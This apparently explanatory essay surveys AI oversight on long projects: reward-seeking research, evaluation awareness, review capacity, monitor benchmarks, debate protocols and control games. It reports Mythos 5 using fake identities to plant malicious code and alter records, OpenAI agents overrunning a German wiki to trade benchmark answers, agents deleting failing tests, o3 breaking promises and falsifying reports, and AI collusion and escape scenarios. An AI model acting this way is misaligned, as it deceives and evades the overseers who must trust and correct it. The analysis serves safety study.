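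A rate of 3.1% could still cause trouble on a long project. If a system met ten independent temptations like those in the test, it would give in to at least one with probability

1 − 0.969^10 ≈ 0.27,

and with fifty temptations the probability would be about 79%. For Mythos 5, five would be enough to bring it to 92%. Ordinary work should present such temptations less often than a test designed to create them. But a project that lasts months will present some, because passwords expire, permissions are missing and other teams are slow to reply.

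In July, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was evaluating Mythos 5, the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic considers this severe overreach and dishonesty. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), which apparently describes the same test, adds that the model kept trying for 34 hours. When someone challenged the code, the model used a false identity to vouch for itself and altered the record of its changes.

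Most of Anthropic's rules for long tasks would have prevented this. The model had 34 hours in which it could have reported that it had no acceptable way to do the task. An operator can often repair a single bad action, but it is much harder to correct a system that keeps going and covers up what it has done. Pachocki thinks recent security incidents involving another company's model, which he doesn't name, were probably examples of the distorted reasoning he warns about.

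The finding about credentials probably also applies to physical engineering, because a system running a building project would order materials, change drawings and schedule crews through ordinary computer accounts. A system that borrowed a manager's login to approve its own change to a foundation would break the same kind of rule. People on site might notice before anyone poured the concrete, but only if the change looked wrong to them.

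### Working for the grader

One explanation for this behaviour is how developers train models for long tasks. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. This may teach a model to do the work well, or it may teach reward-seeking. The two are hard to tell apart because a model that pursues high scores and one that tries to do what its operator wants behave identically as long as the grader gives high scores to what the operator wants.

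Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that its grader preferred some feature *f*, such as double quotation marks in code, while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. The other copy learned the reverse. If *R* is the share of a copy's answers that have the feature, then

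gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, leadership doesn't) − *R*(leadership wants *f*, grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If Højmark and colleagues had put the preferences in the prompt instead, a capable model might have recognized the test and done what it thought the testers wanted.

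The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader when it conflicted with OpenAI's leadership, the model's users or EU law. Their preferences among those other three changed much less, so the later versions had become more responsive to graders in particular. The trend was clear on two of the four tests that the team examined most closely, but weaker and less certain on the other two, including the one most like ordinary programming work.

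A further test used honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to complete its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty |
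|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late one. The late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any of the documents, so it presumably already expected to be graded on whether it finished. A second test, in which a model could avoid trouble only by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

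When the late version believed that its grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more reliably than the early version. Reward-seeking can therefore make a system easier to direct when the grader measures the right thing. On a power station project, a grader can easily confirm that a simulation ran and that every document is present. The grader is much less likely to detect that the system guessed the soil data, and a reward-seeking system would have no reason to disclose the guess.

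Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in most comparisons, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. They also tried the method on two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests when trained by Redwood Research, another safety group. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had developed the stronger tendency to cheat.

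The main evidence comes from short programming tasks and a single training run of an old model, without the safety training that a released model receives. It tells us more about what reinforcement learning encourages than about how often current products behave this way. But released models cheat too. Højmark and colleagues recount that METR found a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The same model built the shooter game from a written brief in Yan and colleagues' experiment.

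### The German wiki

In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents prioritized their benchmark scores while working on the open internet. OpenAI had given them research questions to answer for the benchmark, so they had permission to use the web, Willison explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026). One question concerned cancer statistics in Iowa. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), the test was timed, and thousands of agents traded answers to it on DseWiki, a German site for programmers.

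This continued for about two months. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the agents left roughly 17,000 posts, about 280 a day, on the wiki, which had received some 20 edits in the previous ten years. The site's volunteer moderators spent part of June deleting the agents' posts. OpenAI had only wanted some facts looked up, so the takeover was a side effect.

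Four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, described the posts in a report on 4 September. Von Arx and Slade Byrd had found them in late August while looking for unauthorized behaviour by AI systems. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own monitoring had flagged nothing. That may be too strong, because unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the posts for weeks. They also said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

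OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day and classed it as misalignment, meaning that the agents had failed to follow human intentions. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*, reports that the company compared it with cases it had already disclosed and said that the industry has no standard for reporting such cases. The EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a wiki full of agents' notes does not clearly fit either category. The European Commission has confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the wiki.

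Other researchers soon found traces of what seem to be the same agents elsewhere. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes about 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki and more than 100 messages about the Iowa question on text-sharing sites. Volunteers put the total at 14 or more sites, but most of the finds are small, many lack independent confirmation, and nobody has traced most of them to a particular company.

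The incident shows that a fault in how agents treat a test can persist for weeks across thousands of runs, and that people outside the company may be the first to make it public. Because each agent had a small task, it does not show how one system behaves over a project lasting months. The agents' cooperation is also a warning for any plan that relies on separate systems to check each other's conduct. Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of rapid AI progress, told Axios that he had not expected such obvious misbehaviour so soon.

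### Erratic mistakes and wrong goals

An operator needs to know whether a system fails because it loses its way or because it is steadily working toward something else. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by running models repeatedly on the same tasks. They divided the models' errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which differs from run to run. In the simplest version,

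error = bias² + variance,

incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose a system has to set the height of a floor. If its designs are 3 cm too high on average, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the error is 9 + 1 = 10 and the incoherence is 10%. If they are 1 cm too high on average, with a standard deviation of 3 cm, the error is again 10 but the incoherence is 90%. Averaging four independent designs would reduce the error from 10 to 3.25 in the second case, but only to 9.25 in the first, because all four designs share the average error of 3 cm.

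In every task and model that Hägele and colleagues measured, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models were also more incoherent than smaller ones in several but not all settings. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. The shooter game fits this pattern, since the agents kept undoing their own repairs, which served no goal.

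The wiki agents and Mythos 5 do not fit this pattern. Thousands of agents used the same site for the same purpose, and Mythos 5 pursued one plan for 34 hours. But these cases became news because they were striking, and reporters seldom cover an agent that wanders off and breaks something at random. These cases show that coherent failures happen, but not how common they are.

The measure also has limits. Incoherence is a share of total error, so it can rise because a model's consistent mistakes have fallen faster than its random ones. Low incoherence does not prove that a model has a wrong goal, because a model that lacks some knowledge will also fail the same way each time. Hägele and colleagues mostly used tasks such as exam questions and software repairs, where a model with a different goal would have had little opportunity to show it.

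Erratic mistakes and reward-seeking call for different precautions on a large project. An operator can guard against erratic mistakes by having a system repeat its work and comparing the results, which is easy for a design but impossible for a finished foundation. Repetition does not help if every copy of the system has learned to prioritize its score. Fixing that requires a better grader or different training. Current evidence suggests that operators should expect both kinds of failure, with erratic mistakes probably much more common and reward-seeking more likely to stay hidden.

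### When the system suspects a test

A model that behaves well because it thinks it is being tested may behave differently in real use. In December, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic also found that the model said it suspected this more often than other recent Claude models did, and acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

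A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *w* be the share of test cases in which a model suspects a test, *a* the rate at which it breaks a rule in those cases, and *b* the rate in the others. The measured rate is then

*r* = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*.

Anthropic's 3.1% and AISI's 96% come from different tests. If both held in the same test, and the model never broke a rule when it was suspicious, *b* would be 0.031 / 0.04, or about 78%. But *b* could also be zero, if the model broke rules only when it was suspicious. The measured rate alone doesn't show whether a model nearly always obeys or usually breaks the rule when it thinks nobody is checking.

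Testers could count only the cases in which the model suspected nothing, but a thousand scenarios would supply only about 40 of these. If the model broke no rules in any of them, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate of rule-breaking in such cases was below about 7%. These cases might also be unusual in other ways, since a model is presumably least suspicious when a situation is dull and offers nothing to gain by cheating.

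A model can suspect that it is being tested without believing it, and can still act as it always would. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to behave the same way whether or not it is being observed. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is also too large to dismiss. Greater suspicion may explain part of it, but nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 would return to the old rate without that suspicion.

A system that knows it is being evaluated does not always behave well. OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they took over the wiki, and they presumably knew it, since they traded tips on how to do well. The test scored their answers, not their conduct. Similarly, Højmark and colleagues found that the late version of o3 was honest or dishonest depending on what it thought its grader rewarded. A reward-seeking system would behave well in an alignment test and cheat in a test of ability, and it might treat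 a real project like either one.

A system that mistakes a real situation for an exercise might also do something it would otherwise refuse to do, because it thinks the harm is imaginary. Anthropic warns against deciding too readily that a situation is unreal, to prevent such mistakes. On a building site, one could injure someone.

Researchers have some ways around the problem. Højmark and colleagues used training to change the model's beliefs so that no prompt revealed the experiment, but they doubt this will keep working once models can recognize an implanted belief. Testers can also check whether a model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but this is becoming less informative. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals substantially less about potential misbehaviour than its predecessor's did, so a model may suspect a test without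 mentioning it.

Records of real use avoid some of these difficulties, because most of the work is real. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1, the release before 5.2, fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses involved incidents of the kind it was looking for. In these incidents, the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue an independent goal. Anthropic found no long-running sabotage of this kind, and no sustained attempts to deceive people or avoid oversight. But it also found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to say things it knew were false when instructed to.

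If incidents were independent and occurred in 0.01% of completions, a project that needed 10,000 completions would still have a 63% chance of at least one incident. The true rate in ordinary use could be lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit, or higher, since monitoring counts only the incidents it detects. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, treats monitoring during use and investigating incidents as parts of oversight, along with audits before release. An operator who can't trust a model's test results has to depend more on monitoring and investigation, which both require someone who can recognize bad work.

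## Can people check work they could not have done themselves?

The supervisors of a superhuman system are worse at the job than the system is, so they may not recognize bad work. Paul Christiano thinks this is less of a handicap than it sounds, because in almost every field of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it. A mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea they could not have come up with. Someone who could never build a quantum computer can test whether it works by running experiments on it. Customers can judge software by using it and by asking the programmers for clear explanations and good tests.

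Christiano was responding to MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, in which Yudkowsky argued that a plan people could not have made themselves must draw on facts they do not know. Like the medieval reader with the drawing of an air conditioner, they therefore can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the plan will do. He thought that if people could foresee every effect of a system's actions in some field, the system would have to be much weaker than they are in that field.

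Christiano and Yudkowsky are partly talking about different kinds of checking. In Christiano's examples, people can try out the finished thing, while in Yudkowsky's they must approve a plan before they see any of its results. Christiano's view fits a computer chip, a compiler or a pump, which engineers can run thousands of times under realistic conditions, with little harm if one fails. Yudkowsky's fits a drug whose harm appears after twenty years, or a reactor vessel made of an alloy that nobody has exposed to decades of radiation. A power station involves both, because its builders can run a turbine on a test stand but can't stage the accident that the plant must survive.

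John Wentworth, who imagined the garage fusion generator, attributes much of his disagreement with Christiano to this question. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that Christiano thinks checking work is easy in general, not just easier than producing it. Wentworth finds that if he assumed the same, most of his views on AI would come to resemble Christiano's.

Checking work can be easier than producing it and still be too hard. Often the hard part is knowing what to ask. A customer who tries a program may find that it works and never ask whether another programmer could modify it. Experts also miss subtle faults. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of it for eleven years before one of them found the error.

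Kempe made an honest mistake, and a deliberate fault can be much harder to find. Suppose an accidental bug affects one input in 1,000. Testing 5,000 random inputs will reveal it with probability

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993.

If someone makes the fault appear on only one input in a trillion, the same tests have one chance in 200 million of finding it. Christiano accepts that a maker could disguise useless hardware as useful, but thinks this is usually harder than making useful hardware. He also thinks people could recognize a sound argument against the hardware more easily than anyone could produce the deception. Somebody still has to find that argument, and another AI system might be able to.

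### More changes than a team can read

A team can run out of time even when each check is easy. If reading a design takes a tenth as long as an engineer would take to produce it, reading the output of a system that does the work of 1,000 engineers would take 100 people.

Gholinejad's model of review, in which an agent makes *r* changes a week and the team can read *c* of them, shows what happens past that limit. If *F* is the share of changes built on stale knowledge and *d* is the chance that a reader catches one, the number that escape each week is

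*F* × *r* × (1 − *d*) while *r* is no more than *c*,

*F* × (*r* − *cd*) once *r* is above *c*.

With Gholinejad's illustrative values, *F* is about 0.23, *d* is 0.8 and *c* is 100. Below the limit, every 100 additional changes add about 4.5 escapes. Above it they add about 23, because the team has no time left to read them. Hiring more reviewers, or better ones, therefore makes little difference once the agent is far ahead. At 1,000 changes a week, the model gives these results:

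| What the team does | Escapes per week |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 208 |
| Improves its reading until it never misses a stale-built change | 204 |
| Doubles the number of changes it can read | 190 |
| Cuts the share of stale knowledge from 5% to 1% | 45 |
| Runs an automatic check on every change that catches 90% | 23 |

Gholinejad recommends the last two. One program would flag a recorded fact whenever its source changed, and another would compare each change with the project's recorded decisions and agreements. People would approve the decisions, which are far fewer than the changes. But the second program will pass a change that agrees with an outdated record. Having more agents read the changes would raise *c*, but Gholinejad points out that an agent can't tell any better than a person which facts are still current.

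Some evidence suggests that written project knowledge goes stale. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public projects on GitHub and found that nearly half contained a file of instructions for coding agents. In the typical file that named locations in the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations did not exist, depending on how one interprets the references. But files left unrevised through more project changes did not contain more dead references, so the survey doesn't show that dead references accumulate over time.

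The model may be too optimistic because it keeps the share of stale knowledge fixed, although an agent that makes more changes will put more of the project's records out of date. Gholinejad also has an interest in the conclusion, having developed OSTEON, a Claude Code plugin that performs such checks. Gholinejad reports no measurement of whether the plugin works.

An organization that could provide more oversight may decide against it because of the cost, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes. The paper defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that work needs and the oversight it gets.

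### What developers do instead

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started the work. They set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, then drafted a plan with it and cut the job into pieces small enough to test separately. Afterwards they reviewed the result. They rarely watched an agent work, probably because each piece was small and soon finished.

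Some developers read every line of code that would go into an important product. One said that colleagues rely on the person who submits code to know exactly how it works. But many took shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent when they knew little about a subject. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading lines that "looked legit".

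Checking an agent's code is hard partly because people understand code less well when they did not write it. Several developers also had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something elsewhere. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, which seems fair, but the shortcuts still leave gaps. An agent can depart from its plan, and Gorman has described agents that delete failing tests. One developer gave two agents the same request and felt safer when they agreed, but two agents can misread a request in the same way.

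The habit of trusting an agent on unfamiliar work is the most worrying one for superhuman systems, because nearly all of their work would be unfamiliar to people. These developers checked least in the areas they knew least about. In Gholinejad's model, this lowers *d*, the chance of catching a bad change, where people most need it to be high.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents did smaller jobs than they do now. The researchers and 12 of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft. People with less experience or smaller budgets are unlikely to be more careful.

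### Telling people where to look

If people can't read everything, a second AI system might tell them which parts to read. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests how well models can do this. A model acting as a monitor reads a codebase or the record of an agent's work, then reports the decisions a user should verify and the evidence for each.

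The benchmark has three parts, with 100 cases in each. For SpecGAP, Sun and colleagues deleted 484 conditions from the requirements documents of software projects and left the code alone. A monitor has to find important behaviour in the code that the document doesn't specify, such as how unanswered questions in a test are scored. For SilentSwap, they left the document alone and changed five behaviours in each codebase, so that the code contradicted the document but still passed its existing tests. In one case, a program that should have accepted only exact answers also accepted answers with a similar meaning. FeedbackTrace uses real sessions between people and coding agents, cut off just before the user objected to a decision. The monitor has to find that decision.

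Sun and colleagues also tried to make the monitors' job easier. Their method groups related evidence, links the groups in a graph, and shows the monitor the parts relevant to the task. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for a monitor that read the material directly, and the second is for one that used the graph.

| Monitor | Omitted requirements (F1 score) | Silent changes located (score from 0 to 1) | Cases where the monitor cited relevant evidence for the user's objection |
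|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.510 → 0.558 | 55% → 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.510 → 0.605 | 51% → 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.428 → 0.570 | 55% → 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.188 → 0.258 | 48% → 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.185 → 0.230 | 34% → 37% |

A monitor gets a high F1 score only if it finds most of the omissions and reports few false ones. Even with the graph, the best monitors cited none of the relevant evidence in 39% of the real sessions. Monitors also did worse on longer sessions. For three of the models that read the material directly, the average share of sessions in which they cited relevant evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest. The graph added about 11 percentage points in the longest sessions, less than half of that 25-point fall. The sessions averaged about 54,000 tokens (words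 or pieces of words), far shorter than the record of a project that lasts months.

These scores measure the monitors, and nobody has yet shown that people make better decisions with their help. Sun and colleagues added the method to OpenAI's coding agent Codex for five research tasks. In one, a check on an outside service had passed only because the program reused a stored reply. In another, a new method scored higher than the old one, but the two had unequal search budgets, so the method might not explain the whole gain. Codex disclosed the problem in all five tasks with the added review and in none without it. Five hand-picked cases are too few to establish how often the review would have this effect.

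SpecGAP also covers only half of the specification problem. A monitor that does well on it could report that a reactor design contains a cooling system nobody asked for. A missing backup cooling system that the order never mentioned is harder to notice, because there is nothing in the design to flag.

### Critique, decomposition and debate

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker supervisors judge the work of stronger systems, often with help from other AI. The simplest method is critique, in which one model lists faults in another's work, so a person has to check only those faults. In earlier experiments summarized in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), critiques by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was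 also harder to criticize.

Decomposition splits a question that nobody can answer into smaller questions that people can answer. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did this when they split a job into testable pieces. Somebody must still check that the pieces fit together, and on a large project that can be as hard as answering the original question. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a more ambitious version, recursive reward modelling, in which models that have learned to predict people's preferences give feedback that helps to train stronger models.

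Debate combines critique with decomposition. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a large change to a program. The first debater submits the change, and the second says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the calculation step by step to show that the value is right. The second disputes a single step, which relies on a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second answers that the program uses a different version. A human judge can look up the version in a minute and decide who is right without understanding the rest of the program.

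In theory, the judge needs to read very little of a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that if a circuit of *g* logic gates can compute the answer to a question, the judge needs to inspect at most log₂ *g* + 3 bits of the debate. For a billion gates, that is about 33 bits, each equivalent to a yes-or-no answer. The result assumes that both debaters always find the best move.

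### Arguments too complex to judge

Real debaters can't always find the best move, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that the number is not prime. The dishonest one divides all the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. One of these claims must be false, but nobody knows an efficient way to find out which. The honest debater can challenge only one range and will almost certainly pick the wrong one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also arisen unplanned in experiments. A safety case for a reactor could have the same flaw, with a thousand plausible steps and one false step that neither debater can locate.

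Prover–estimator debate, the method that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes the opponent's job. The prover still splits the claim into smaller ones. The estimator doesn't have to find the false one, and only gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They split that claim in the same way, and so on until a person can judge what remains. Let *p* be the estimator's probability for the last claim, and let *h* be 1 if the person finds it true and 0 if not. Let *a* be 1 if the prover called the probability too low and −1 if the prover called it too high. The prover then earns

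*a* × (*h* − *p*),

and the estimator loses the same amount. In earlier rounds, the estimator's next set of probabilities takes the place of the person's verdict.

Suppose the prover hides one false claim among ten, and neither side can tell which it is. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. It gains nothing on average, so hiding a fault that nobody can find no longer benefits it. An honest prover does better. If the estimator gives a true claim only a 50% chance, the prover can say that 50% is too low and gain 0.5 when the person confirms the claim.

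The estimator can also defeat an honest argument by assigning a little doubt to many of its steps, if the conclusion depends on all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities of the parts do not greatly affect the conclusion. They define stability with a number ρ: if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong. (Their first version defined stability incorrectly, and a corrected proof followed.) The method rejects even a true claim if no stable argument for it exists.

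Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. The first debater splits a claim into parts. The second either wins by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, or picks a part to dispute. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on a subject support it, and the first debater says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers cited in its favour must be wrong or misdescribed, so a random pick exposes the lie at least one time in four, and ρ is 4. If the first debater claims only 50 papers out of 99, one bad paper overturns the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it.

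Debate can greatly reduce the amount of checking required. With ρ = 4 and five levels of argument, one debate has at least a 1/4^5, or one in 1,024, chance of catching a lie. About 3,000 debates would catch it 95% of the time. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging about 9.5 billion small claims. The new protocol also works for each individual question, while the older one worked only on average. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better without further assumptions about human judgment.

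How much this would help an engineer depends on the design. If a pipe is safe only when all of its 1,000 welds are sound, one bad weld makes the claim of safety false, and inspecting one weld at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. ρ is then 1,000, and debate saves no work compared with inspecting every weld. If any one of three pumps can cool the reactor alone, the claim that it will stay cool is false only when all three are faulty, so inspecting any one of them would expose a false claim, and ρ is 1. Engineers already build in spare parts to survive failures, and these results suggest that spare parts also make a design easier for outsiders to check, at least when the parts don't all fail for the same reason.

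### How well do weaker judges do?

Elasky and colleagues tested a simple form of debate with real models. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, the same model acts as a critic and agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They compared this with "consultancy", in which the judge hears only from the proposer. The last column shows how much the critic improved the judge's score out of 100, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

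| Strong model and judge | Task | Strong model solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

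The first row supports Christiano's view, because a judge that could solve only one problem in eight still benefited from a critic that could solve five in eight. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, with almost no increase in rejected correct answers. Accepting fewer wrong answers matters in training, because approving a bad answer teaches a model to produce more like it.

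Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two pairings, judges did much less of their own checking after hearing from a critic. They summarized the critic's objection and took it on trust, like the developer who felt safer when two agents agreed. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The problems were also short, and nothing suggests that the critics were trying to mislead anyone.

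Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens when the stronger model is trying to get past its overseer. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict the result of a match from the difference between two players' scores. If the overseer has rating *G* and its opponent has rating *H*, the overseer wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

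On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in 11. Engels and colleagues had models of different strengths play four games against each other. In Mafia, five players try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, two debaters argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. The other two involve finding a backdoor in a program and stopping an AI from escaping a fictional company. For each game, the researchers fitted lines relating a model's general ability to its skill as overseer and as opponent.

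They then estimated how well people could oversee a strong system through a chain of models. A trusted model would check a slightly stronger one, which would become the trusted checker for the next. Every link has to hold, so a chain of five links that are each 95% reliable would work only 77% of the time. With the best number of links for each game, and a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, they estimated these success rates:

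| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors | 10.0% |
| Preventing escape | 9.4% |

Debate's rate of 51.7% is the highest of the four, but it is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates. All four rates fall further as the gap widens. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American standard for nuclear reactors, which requires the chance of core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year.

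The trends within the games are more mixed than the final figures. Debate gave encouraging results, since stronger judges did better and stronger debaters were no more persuasive. In the backdoor game, stronger attackers gained more than stronger overseers because more of their backdoors worked, though the working ones were no better hidden. The models date from early 2025 or before and were role-playing, and linear trends fitted to short games may not hold for later systems. The percentages are therefore too uncertain to plan around, but they give no reason to expect oversight to keep up by itself.

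There is little experience with these oversight protocols outside experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported in October no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. According to Li and colleagues, a method close to debate has been useful in mathematics. They mention a large training run in which one model criticized proofs and another criticized the criticisms.

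Every method that sets one AI system against another also assumes that the two won't cooperate. Yudkowsky expects that assumption to fail once systems can reason reliably about each other's code, because the AI producing a design could offer the AI checking it a share of the gains from getting a dangerous design approved. Today's systems are far from making such bargains. The agents on the German wiki helped each other without being told to, but they were all looking for the same answers, whereas in a debate one system wins only if the other loses. Developers could make cooperation harder by using models from different companies as critics, although models trained on similar data may still miss the same faults.

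A debate must also end in a question that a person can judge correctly. The dispute about the program ended with a version number that anyone could look up. If two systems disagree about whether a new alloy will crack after thirty years in a reactor, they may narrow the dispute to the behaviour of a single crystal boundary, and the judge may still have no way to decide.

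## When can a proof or a physical test settle whether the work is right?

If two systems disagree about a mathematical proof that is written out in full detail, a computer can settle the dispute by checking whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a small program called the kernel does the checking. Someone who trusts the kernel only needs to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it relies on, so the proof can be far longer than any person could read.

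### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took about a year to repair. Mathematicians expected that translating the repaired proof into Lean would take years. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that an earlier project of this kind, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been leading a team translating Wiles's proof since 2024. In September 2026 he conceded in *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, that Anthropic had finished first.

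Dozens of Anthropic's Claude agents wrote the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August. People set the goal in one line of Lean and wrote no other Lean or mathematics, according to the day-by-day account in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. They occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon.

The first attempts failed. The agents had some early success, but Anthropic reports that they soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, says they also duplicated one another's work. The run succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab members had helped build. Prove2Me keeps a graph of statements with the final theorem at the top. An agent proves a statement by assuming simpler ones below it, and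 other agents then prove those. The agents could see from the graph what still needed proof, so none had to remember the whole project.

Trying to prove a false statement wastes time, so the agents usually checked each other's statements first. On the ninth day they corrected one that was false as written, and less than three hours later they had proved its whole branch. On the last day a reviewer approved a false statement because the reviewer had argued that a certain case would work out. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample. The agents were bad at predicting how long the work would take. On the fifth morning their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, but they finished it that evening.

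The finished proof has about 13 million lines and uses 29,511 theorems. Suppose nobody had checked these theorems and each had a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The chance that all of them were right would be

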